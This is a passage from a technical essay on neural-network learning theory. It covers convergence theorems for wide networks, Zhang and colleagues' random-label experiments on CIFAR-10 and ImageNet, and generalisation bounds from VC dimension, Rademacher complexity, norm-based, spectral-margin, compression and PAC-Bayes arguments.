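The margin γ can be large when the labels follow a simple rule. In one example, the label depends on only two of the d inputs and γ is at least 1/(60d), while the data set can have up to 2^d examples, so 1/γ grows no faster than ln n. With random labels, γ is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so 1/γ⁸ is at least (20n)⁴ and the width is again polynomial in n.

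Even when the labels allow the largest possible margin, γ = 1/2, Ji and Telgarsky's theorem requires a very wide network. For n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a loss target low enough to force zero error, their formula gives more than 5 billion units. They also derive a bound on test error from the margin, and it does not depend on the width m once m exceeds the required minimum. A PAC bound therefore does not have to grow with width. However, this one is vacuous for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples, because it exceeds 100 per cent even at γ = 1/2.

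In all these proofs the hidden weights stay close to their starting values. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) drops that restriction and proves convergence with both layers trained and only 4 ln(n/δ) hidden units. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, so that fitting one example barely affects the others. Gradient descent then reaches zero error if each example starts with at least one active unit whose output weight has the right sign. A random unit meets this condition with probability 1/4, so the chance that none of m units meets it for a given example is (3/4)^m. By the union bound, about 3.5 ln(n/δ) units are enough for every example to start with such a unit. The proof then shows that these examples always keep at least one. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, 56 units are enough by the theorem.

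Random inputs are this close to orthogonal only if d is at least of order n², which for 50,000 examples means billions of input dimensions. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the theorem would cover about 55 examples, ignoring constants. The parameter count p is also large, of order n² log n, because each of the log n units has n² weights. The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps and output weights that start at least as large as the hidden weights they multiply. The default settings of PyTorch, a standard software library, do not meet these assumptions. When inputs are highly correlated, the units can all turn towards a single direction early in training, and the network may then never fit the data.

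| Result | Size required | Main assumptions | Width for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | m of order n⁶ | no parallel inputs, λ₀ and δ fixed | 10²⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, smooth | p of order n² | random inputs | 810,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, ReLU | p of order n⁴/d² | random inputs | 220 million |
| Ji and Telgarsky | m of order ln²n | classification, fixed margin | over 5 billion |
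| Dana and colleagues | m of order ln n | nearly orthogonal inputs | does not apply |

The widths ignore constants, except in the row for Ji and Telgarsky, whose theorem states them.

Gradient descent needs far less than this in practice. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained networks on n = 100 random inputs with random labels, varying the width m and the input dimension d up to 25 and repeating each combination ten times. Training succeeded almost as soon as md exceeded 100, whereas their theorem for smooth units requires md of order 10,000. With 200 inputs, the boundary between failure and success was even closer to md = n.

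An earlier theorem by Soudry and Carmon, which Du and colleagues describe, has the same threshold. When md is at least n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But the loss of a ReLU network has corners where it is not differentiable, and the theorem does not rule out gradient descent ending at one of them. No proof in the table explains why gradient descent succeeds when p is just above n.

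### Training on random labels

The best-known demonstration of how easily large networks reach zero error is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained standard image-classification networks twice each on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random choice from the ten classes. The random labels had no connection with the pictures, but they stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them.

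Everything else was the same in both runs, including the network, the step sizes and the training method, stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a few examples. For the comparison below, the researchers turned off the usual methods for limiting overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. All five networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

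| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

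Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer during training. Guessing would give 10 per cent test accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped them classify new photographs.

The network in the last row is the closest to those in the convergence theorems, since it has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It has 24 parameters per photograph and only 512 units, yet it fitted over 99 per cent of the random labels. Unlike the networks in the theorems, it had ten outputs and trained all its weights, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between 512 units and hundreds of millions.

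Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the settings they had chosen for the true labels, and a larger version of Inception reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, and again without measures against overfitting, the same network reached 99.53 per cent training accuracy and 59.80 per cent test accuracy.

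Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 photographs with random noise, Inception began to fit the noise sooner than it fitted real photographs with random labels. They suggest that noise images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. Under the convergence proof, greater separation would help because inputs that point in similar directions make the smallest eigenvalue of H small, and differences between their labels then take a long time to fit.

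In another experiment they randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of randomisation, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing, as the share of random labels grew.

Using the same training procedure, Inception reached zero training error on both the true labels and random labels. It then classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, but only 10 per cent after training on the random ones. Whatever makes zero error easy to reach therefore cannot by itself explain good predictions, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude.

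### How depth can obstruct training

Width makes zero error easier to reach, but extra layers can make it harder. Chen and Moore construct weights that give zero error and describe two obstacles that can keep gradient descent from reaching them.

Slow progress can keep gradient descent from reaching zero error. The gradient for a weight in the first layer includes the product of the activation function's slopes at all later layers. In a smoothed version of ReLU, the slope is close to zero for negative inputs. If it were 0.1 at each of ten layers, the product would be 10⁻¹⁰, and the weight would hardly change.

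The other concerns the Jacobian J, a matrix with n rows and p columns that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The kernel matrix is H = JJᵀ, so its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the rows of J are linearly independent. If training reaches weights where the rows are dependent, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and gradient descent cannot reduce some patterns of residuals at that point. In an extreme case, every unit in a ReLU layer outputs zero on every training example. The network then gives all the examples the same output, and the weights that could change this have zero gradient.

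Chen and Moore show that with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and linearly independent inputs, the rows of J can become dependent only if all the output weights are zero, which is very unlikely to happen during training. Each further layer adds ways for the rows to become dependent, but they stay independent wherever the weight matrices after the first layer have full rank, including in a region around the solutions that Chen and Moore construct. Ordinary gradient descent also takes finite steps, so it will almost surely jump over the exact points where the rank of J drops, although its path afterwards may differ from the one predicted by the theory of infinitely small steps.

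Chen and Moore do not establish how often training runs into this kind of trouble. Ji and Telgarsky cite several proofs that gradient descent reaches low training error in deep networks that are wide enough, so depth is not always an obstacle. In the random-label experiment, the network with three hidden layers fitted every label, while the network with one hidden layer missed 0.66 per cent. However, the deeper network also had about 40 per cent more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

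## The view that a network's capacity must be limited

The oldest explanation of generalisation in learning theory is that a good fit to the training data is evidence about new examples only if the learner chose from a class of limited capacity. Capacity is the number of different labellings that the class can produce on a set of inputs. If a class can produce all of them, it can fit any labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence of where the labels came from. Networks that fit random labels seem to have this capacity, yet some of them predict well. On this view, either something other than the number of parameters limits their capacity, or the data are much simpler than the worst case. The main support for the view is a theorem that covers every possible learner.

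### VC dimension

The PAC bound for a finite class depends on |H|, the number of hypotheses in the class, which is infinite even for straight lines in the plane. But those lines can label a given sample in only finitely many ways, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis built a theory on counting these labellings instead.

Suppose the shopper draws a straight line across the square of colours and softnesses and calls every mango on one side "good". Three mangoes that do not lie on a line have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and for each labelling there is a straight line that produces it. Four mangoes have 16 labellings, and lines never produce them all. If the four are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one mango lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

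A class of functions shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Its VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set it shatters. For lines in the plane, V = 3, and for hyperplanes in d dimensions, V = d + 1.

Once n exceeds V, the number of labellings grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A theorem of Sauer's puts it at no more than (en/V)^V, which is a fixed power of n. Lines produce at most n² − n + 2 labellings of n points, so for 100 mangoes they produce at most 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ that exist. A more careful version of the union bound can use this count in place of |H|. It shows that a number of examples of order

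(V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for every function in H with zero training error to have a test error of at most ε, whatever the source of the data.

### Why every learner fails on some data source

Finite VC dimension is also necessary. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, use a theorem by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, which applies when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100. Take any learner that uses fewer than

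(V − 1) / (32ε)

examples. There is then a data source that some function in H labels perfectly, but on which the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at least δ. "Any learner" means any rule for turning a sample into a function. It can start from a prior, follow gradient descent, or return a function outside H.

The proof constructs the difficult source from V points that H shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other V − 1, the rare points, share the remaining 8ε equally. A sample of (V − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average (V − 1)/4 draws of rare points, so at least three-quarters of the rare points are typically missing from it.

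We label each rare point by tossing a coin. H shatters the points, so some function in H matches the labels. The labels in the sample don't help predict those of the missing points, so the learner gets each missing point wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error is therefore at least ½ × ¾ × 8ε = 3ε. This is an average over all possible labellings, so at least one fixed labelling gives an average error of 3ε or more, and we use that labelling to define the source.

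Photographs are presumably nothing like this source, since the labels of some cat photographs help in labelling others. But a guarantee that holds for every source must also hold for this one. So when n is below (V − 1)/(32ε), any guarantee for a network must assume something about the data, for example that a much smaller network could have produced the labels, or that inputs with different labels lie far apart.

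The theorem restricts the data sources, not the network. A learner with an enormous class of functions can still succeed if the data come from a limited set of sources and, among the functions that fit the data, it tends to choose ones that suit those sources. I think the most defensible form of the capacity view is that something must be limited, but not necessarily the number of parameters.

### The VC dimension of a network

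Baum and Haussler bounded the VC dimension of networks of threshold units by counting labellings one unit at a time. The first unit draws a flat boundary, so it can label the n inputs in only a limited number of ways. Each of those ways fixes what the next unit receives, which that unit can also label in only a limited number of ways. Multiplying over all N units gives at most (Nen/p)^p labellings for a network with p weights and thresholds. This is below 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings, once n reaches 2p log₂(eN), so the VC dimension is less than 2p log₂(eN).

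For a lower bound, Baum's method of marking off points with thin slabs shows that a network with one hidden layer of m threshold units can shatter about md points, which is roughly its number of parameters when m and d are large. The VC dimension of such a network is therefore its parameter count, to within a logarithmic factor.

Baum and Haussler suggested that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the right number of examples for a network with p weights and error ε is about p/ε. For 10 per cent error this means ten examples per weight, a rule of thumb that Widrow had already proposed and that they thought worked fairly well in practice. The theorem they proved requires far more examples, (32p/ε) ln(32N/ε) for a network of N units, which is about 3,300 per weight when N = 100 and ε = 0.1. They made no serious attempt to reduce the constant. They also showed that if a learner sets most weights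 to zero, the bound needs to count only the remaining weights, although the logarithm is larger.

ReLU networks can have a higher VC dimension because depth adds to it. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension among ReLU networks with p parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of

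pL log(p/L) and pL log p.

The lower bound comes from a network designed to store many labels in one weight, like Vardi and colleagues' later construction. Another network of the same size may therefore have a smaller VC dimension. In the upper bound, a parameter in the first layer counts about L times, and one in the last layer counts once.

A deep, fully connected network with L layers of constant width m has about m²L parameters and a VC dimension of at most order m²L² log(mL). If this bound is close to the true value, doubling either the width or the depth roughly quadruples the data needed. With a single hidden layer, doubling the width only doubles the data needed, apart from the logarithmic factor.

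### The bound for 1.7 million parameters

Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers of 512 units has 1,735,178 parameters. That count matches an input of photographs cropped to 28 × 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d = 2,352. For a two-class version, the detailed formula in Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues' upper bound gives a VC dimension of at most about 116 million.

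Baum's slabs give a lower limit for the same network. Three ReLU units can form a narrow tent that is positive inside a slab and zero outside it. The first hidden layer has enough units for 170 tents, each covering 2,352 points with the rarer label, and the later layers can pass their sum to the output. Since the rarer label applies to at most half the points, the network can shatter at least 2 × 170 × 2,352 points, or about 800,000.

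The standard uniform convergence bound, as Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) state it in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, limits the generalisation gap to

√[(8V ln(2en/V) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / n].

This formula is meaningful only when n is at least V. Even the simpler quantity √(V/n), which leaves out the constants and logarithms, is far too large for 50,000 photographs:

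| Value used for V | V | √(V/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit from slabs | 800,000 | 400% |
| Number of parameters | 1.7 million | 590% |
| Upper bound | 116 million | 4,800% |

The bound is vacuous in every row. With V at its lower limit, it would take about 7 billion photographs for the full formula to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points.

A sharper proof could reduce that number, but not to 50,000. The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues implies that any learner needs at least 250,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent on every source that this network could label perfectly.

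### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on whichever set of points is easiest to shatter, and real photographs might be harder. Rademacher complexity removes this objection by using the actual inputs. Give each of the n inputs a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function in H that agrees best with these labels, and average its agreement over all the random labellings:

R = average over σ of the largest value of (1/n)[σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)].

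A single fixed function has R = 0, because it agrees with half the labels on average. A class that fits every labelling has R = 1. For four mangoes at the corners of a square, a line can fit 14 of the 16 labellings perfectly. On the other two it can match three of the four labels, which counts as 0.5, so R = (14 + 2 × 0.5)/16, or about 0.94. R falls as the sample grows, and for lines it is at most 0.43 on 100 mangoes and at most 0.06 on 10,000.

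With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most R plus a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n). Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could fit random labels on real photographs, and conclude that R is close to 1 even for those photographs, which makes the bound trivial. They used ten classes but expect the same result with two.

R depends on the inputs and the class but not on the true labels, so it is the same whether the labels are right or random. The network with three hidden layers had a generalisation gap of 48 percentage points on the true labels and 90 on random ones. A bound that covers both runs must be at least 90 percentage points. A tighter bound for the true labels needs a quantity that differs between the two trained networks, and the size of their weights is an obvious candidate.

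### Counting the size of the weights instead

Suppose two mangoes with different labels are only 0.01 apart, and the network must output +1 for one and −1 for the other. Its output must then change at a rate of 200 per unit of distance, which takes large weights. Limiting the size of the weights therefore rules out labellings that alternate between close neighbours, however many weights there are.

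A network can be made wider without increasing the total magnitude of its output weights. For example, replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with half its output weight, adds parameters but changes neither that total nor the function the network computes.

Bartlett turned this idea into a bound in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, the conference version of a paper published in full in 1998. The proof replaces shattering with a stricter condition, which requires that for every labelling the outputs lie at least γ from a reference level, on the correct side. The fat-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which this is possible.

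Bartlett considered sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. For a network with two layers, suppose the magnitudes of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, and every input coordinate is at most B in size. The fat-shattering dimension is then at most of order

B² A⁶ ln(d) / γ⁴,

apart from logarithms. The width m does not appear, so the result holds even for an unlimited number of hidden units, when the VC dimension is infinite. The price is a high power of A. Doubling the weights multiplies the bound by 64, and the power grows with depth.

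In the corresponding error bound, a training example counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly by a margin of at least γ. Bartlett suggested that the result might explain why networks often performed well with far fewer training examples than weights. It also supported weight decay and early stopping, two common ways to keep weights small. But the proof requires units with bounded outputs, so it doesn't cover ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit.

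Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved bounds for ReLU. One of them uses the Frobenius norm of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If F is the product of these norms over all L layers and r is the length of the longest input, then

R ≤ 2^(L−1) × F × r × √(2/n).

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) combines bounds of this kind with a margin γ, giving a capacity proportional to the product of 4 times each squared norm, divided by γ².

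Limiting the size of the weights can limit a network's capacity regardless of its width, but only under some measures of size. Suppose we limit only the Euclidean length of the weights entering each unit. We can replace a unit with m identical copies and add a new unit that averages them, giving each copy a weight of 1/m. The averaging unit's weights have length √(m × 1/m²) = 1/√m, so this measure shrinks by a factor of √m while the function stays the same. Neyshabur and colleagues use this construction to show that, with three or more layers, wide networks can shatter any number of points while the measure stays as small as we like. Limiting the sum of the squares of all the weights avoids this problem because every copy adds to the sum. But they prove that a capacity bound based on the total size of the weights must still grow exponentially with depth.

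The formula for R doesn't contain the width m, but the norms in it may grow with m. A layer with m² random weights of variance 1/m roughly preserves the length of its input. Its Frobenius norm is about √m, which is 23 for a width of 512, so the product of these norms over several layers is very large. Each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, is only about 2 at any large width.

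### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used spectral norms for most of the bound. For a network with several outputs, the margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest of the others. For ReLU networks without biases, a simple version of their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, test error is at most

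(fraction of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + order of [r S ln(W) / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)],

apart from further logarithms. Here r is the typical length of an input, W is the largest of the input dimension and the layer widths, and

S = (s₁ × … × s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, and bᵢ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in that layer.

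Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any prediction, so dividing by the margin γ alone would not make sense. It also makes the product of spectral norms, S, ten times as large, so r S/γ stays the same.

Width appears explicitly only in ln(W), but it also affects the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ. This ratio is about 1 if a single unit carries nearly all the weight in its layer, and can reach m if the weight is spread evenly. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes the same bound with a factor of √m in front and 1/√m in the norm term. These factors cancel, so width affects the bound through the norms.

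To test whether S is a useful measure, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error, but the sum of squared weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but once divided by S and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The bound therefore distinguishes two cases that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not.

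The adjusted margins also ranked data sets sensibly. They were much larger for MNIST, handwritten digits that many methods classify with about 1 per cent error, than for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, with similar photographs in 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay made no visible difference.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use the formula to compare distributions of margins, not to give a single figure for the error. A rough calculation suggests that such a figure would be vacuous (above 100 per cent) for Zhang and colleagues' network with three hidden layers. An output's length is at most the input's length times the product of the spectral norms, so r(s₁ × … × s_L)/γ is at least about 0.7 for any γ that the margins reach. If the weights are spread as evenly as random ones, the bracket in S, raised to the power 3/2, is about 1,560. Dividing this by √50,000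 and multiplying by 0.7 gives about 490 per cent, before including the constant and the logarithms.

Training could reduce the estimate by concentrating each layer's weight in a few directions. But in the convergence theorems for very wide networks, the hidden weights barely change during training, so they stay spread across many directions. Doubling the width then nearly doubles the estimate, which makes the bound worse.

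This type of bound is compatible with the lower bound for every learner because its value depends on the trained network. If the labels have no pattern, the margins will be small relative to the weights, and the bound will be too large to be useful. Instead of assuming in advance that the data are favourable, one can measure the margins after training. It remains unexplained why training on photographs should produce favourable margins, and Nagarajan and Kolter have questioned whether any bound based on uniform convergence can explain generalisation in deep learning.

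### A bound that depends on the teacher's width

Yu and colleagues derive the margin by assuming that a small network, the teacher, computes the true labels. The teacher has one hidden layer of width m*, all its weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and its output has the right sign and an absolute value of at least c on every possible example. The trained network has the same form and limits on its weights, but a larger width m. Training must minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss and keeps falling as the outputs move further in the right direction.

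With probability at least 1 − δ, every ReLU network that minimises this loss has a test error of at most order

m*/(cm) + d(m* + c)√ln(4d) / (c√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

For fixed c, d, ε and δ, it is therefore enough for m to exceed order m* and n to exceed order m*². The width m has no upper limit, and increasing it lowers the first term.

The proof fills the wide network with copies of the teacher. Each copy takes m* units plus one for the teacher's output bias, so about k = m/(m* + 1) copies fit. Together they give every example the right sign with a margin of at least kc. The network that minimises the loss must have an average loss no higher than that of the combined copies, so all but a small fraction of the training examples must have margins above kc/2.

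The limits on the weights bound the wide network's Rademacher complexity by a term of order dm/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The guarantee depends on this bound divided by the margin. The bound and the margin both grow in proportion to m, so the width cancels and leaves dm*/(c√n).

So the result is a norm and margin bound in which the teacher guarantees the margin. The argument depends on limiting individual weights, which ordinary training does not do, so that the network can produce large outputs only by using many units. The guarantee also depends on the loss. Yu and colleagues prove that there is a data source on which, for any number of examples, some minimisers of squared error do no better than guessing once the network is wide enough. A loss that reaches its minimum at a perfect fit does not favour a large margin, so zero error is not enough for their guarantee.

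The constants are very large. The mango network can serve as a teacher with d = 2, m* = 2 and c = 0.1, provided no mango lies too close to the boundary between good and bad. By the formula in the proof, bringing just the second term down to 0.1 takes about 4.6 billion mangoes. The bound from counting functions required 530 mangoes for a network of the same size with 8-bit parameters.

The capacity that matters in this setting is the teacher's. Yu and colleagues show that, for some sources with a teacher of width m*, some minimiser will probably have a high error if there are fewer than order dm* examples. This holds for every width m of the trained network. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed is roughly the square of this lower bound, so the right dependence on m* remains open.

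### A bound that does not depend on architecture

Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, assume nothing about a teacher. They require the number of examples n to be at most the input dimension d, the training inputs to be linearly independent, and each layer to be no wider than the one before it. Under these conditions, they write down zero-error weights directly.

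As in Chen and Moore's setting, a linear map can fit any labels, and the first layer applies one. If the labels are non-negative, ReLU leaves them unchanged. Every later layer copies the values it receives, and any spare units contribute zero, so adding width or depth doesn't change the function.

For these weights, the mean squared error on a test set is at most the average, over the test examples, of

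[distance between the test input and a training input, after the first layer, + distance between their labels]²,

using the training example that makes this smallest. The bound contains no probability, so it is not a PAC bound. It also doesn't require the training and test examples to come from the same distribution, which Bapu and colleagues count as an advantage. But calculating it requires the labels of the test examples, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly.

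Bapu and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, using networks with one hidden layer. The training sets had 20 to 200 images, and the test set had 20. The bound averaged 1.22 times the true test error for the constructed weights, and the average was the same after running gradient descent from those weights. For networks trained in the usual way from random weights, the bound averaged 34.5 times the test error.

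The independence from architecture therefore comes from n ≤ d, which lets a linear map fit the data, and from choosing a solution whose later layers do nothing. Ordinary training does not select that solution. The limit on n is restrictive even on MNIST, because many pixels are blank in every image, so the inputs stop being linearly independent at around 550 examples.

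## The view that trained networks generalise because they can be described briefly

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity depend on every function a network could compute. Training returns only one of those functions, and it may be much simpler than the network's size suggests. A small change to the PAC bound for a finite class replaces the size of the class with the length of a description of the function that training found. On this view, networks trained on real labels generalise because they have short descriptions, while networks trained on random labels have only long ones.

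### Dividing δ unequally

The finite-class argument allows a total probability of δ that a bad function fits the data by luck, and in effect divides δ equally among the |H| functions. An unequal division also works. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior P that gives each function h a probability P(h), with a total of at most 1, and we allot δP(h) to each function.

If h has a test error above ε, it fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). This is no more than h's allotment of δP(h) when

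ε ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

So each function gets its own threshold, and we call h bad if its test error exceeds that threshold. By the union bound, the probability that any bad function fits the data is at most the sum of the allotments, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function with zero training error therefore satisfies

test error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

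The size of the class H does not appear in this bound, called the Occam bound, and H can even be infinite, provided we can list its members. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a uniform prior, P(h) = 1/|H|, reduces it to the finite-class bound.

A file format can define a prior. Suppose a code, fixed in advance, describes each function by a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If h takes ℓ bits, we can set P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), because these probabilities add up to at most 1 for any such code. Then ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. An ordinary file of C bits does not mark its own end, so we add 2 ln C to the total to account for specifying its length.

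### A million parameters in 10,000 bits

Take a network with a million parameters of 8 bits each, trained to zero error on 50,000 examples with two labels. Stored directly, it takes 8 million bits, and the bound is about 11,000 per cent. Now suppose that a program can reproduce the same function from a 10,000-bit file. With δ = 0.05, the bound becomes

(6,931 + 18 + 3) / 50,000 ≈ 13.9 per cent.

We would need about 70,000 examples, instead of 55 million, to guarantee that a network with a 10,000-bit description has an error rate of at most 10 per cent. The bound would be the same for a network with a billion parameters if its description were also 10,000 bits long.

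Almost none of the 2^8,000,000 possible settings of the weights can be compressed to 10,000 bits, because there are only 2^10,000 files of that length. But training can be restricted to compressible settings. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) start from random weights and let training move them only along a limited number of random directions. A short seed for a random-number generator reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so the file can store the seed instead of them, along with the distance moved along each direction. With 2,400 directions and 4 bits per distance, the distances take 9,600 bits, which leaves 400 for the seed and a table of the 16 permitted distances.

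Compression usually introduces some training errors. The bound then becomes

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

If the 10,000-bit network gets 2 per cent of the training examples wrong, this formula gives an upper bound of 28 per cent on its test error. A sharper version of the same argument lowers the bound to about 19 per cent.

A network that fits random labels almost certainly has no short description. At most 2^(n−20) functions have descriptions of n − 20 bits or fewer, so the probability that any of them matches n random binary labels is at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. Describing a network that fits 50,000 random labels therefore almost certainly takes nearly 50,000 bits or more, and at that length the Occam bound is vacuous.

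The Occam bound does not conflict with the theorem that every learner needs many examples for some data source. The proof of that theorem uses a source whose labels are coin tosses. A function that matches those labels has a long description, so the bound is large.

### From one function to a region of weights

Describing one exact setting of the weights wastes bits if many nearby settings work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid that waste by covering a probability distribution Q over weights. Someone using Q draws new weights for each prediction. As Lotfi and colleagues state McAllester's bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every Q satisfies

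average test error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)],

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The prior P must be fixed before the data are seen, but Q can depend on them in any way.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the densities of Q and the prior P. It measures how much information is needed to specify Q given the prior. If Q is the prior restricted to a region containing a fraction v of its probability, the divergence is ln(1/v). For a single function h, v = P(h), so the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which is the description length of h.

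Suppose the prior P for one weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If the network works only when that weight lies in an interval of width 0.02, a uniform Q on that interval has a divergence from P of ln 100, or about 4.6. For an interval of width 0.2, the divergence is only 2.3. If the weight has no effect on the predictions, Q can be the same as the prior for that weight, and the divergence is zero. When the weights are independent under both Q and P, their divergences add up, so a network with a million parameters can have a small total divergence if most of them need little or no adjustment from the prior.

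A flat minimum is a solution whose weights can change considerably without raising the training error much. This lowers the divergence because Q can spread over a large region around the solution. Compression lowers the divergence by finding a solution that has high probability under a suitable prior. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) use both in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They take the size of a compressed network and subtract the bits that specify its weights more precisely than its accuracy requires.

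Flatness alone is an unreliable measure. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing its output weight by ten leaves the function unchanged, but makes the error more sensitive to a given change in the output weight. The divergence measures the size of the region relative to a fixed prior, so the bound depends on more than local flatness.

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains for flatness by moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then using the gradient there to update the original weights. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (Sun and Lin, 2026) proves that, for wide networks with one hidden layer and data separable with a margin, the expected gap between test and training loss is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound avoids the dependence on the number of parameters found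 in earlier PAC-Bayes analyses of the method. However, the theorem requires ρ to shrink at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of training steps. It also allows ρ = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent, so it does not show that flatness causes the small gap.

### Measured bounds for image classifiers

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first useful numerical bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They used 55,000 MNIST images, grouped into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. After training each network in the usual way, they ran a second optimisation to find a distribution Q around the trained weights that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible.

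Both Q and the prior were normal distributions, with the prior centred on the random weights from which training started. If weight i has mean wᵢ and variance sᵢ under Q, and mean w⁰ᵢ and variance λ under the prior, then

KL(Q‖P) = ½ × the sum over all weights of [sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) + (wᵢ − w⁰ᵢ)²/λ].

A weight adds nothing to the description length if it stays at its starting value and tolerates noise of variance λ, and the weights that add most are those that move far from their starting values or need precise values.

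| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
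| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

For the first network, the divergence was only about 0.01 per parameter. In networks with two hidden layers, raising the width from 300 to 1,200 multiplied the number of parameters by seven but raised the bound only from 17.0 to 22.3 per cent. The divergence was 39 times as large with random labels as with true labels for the same architecture.

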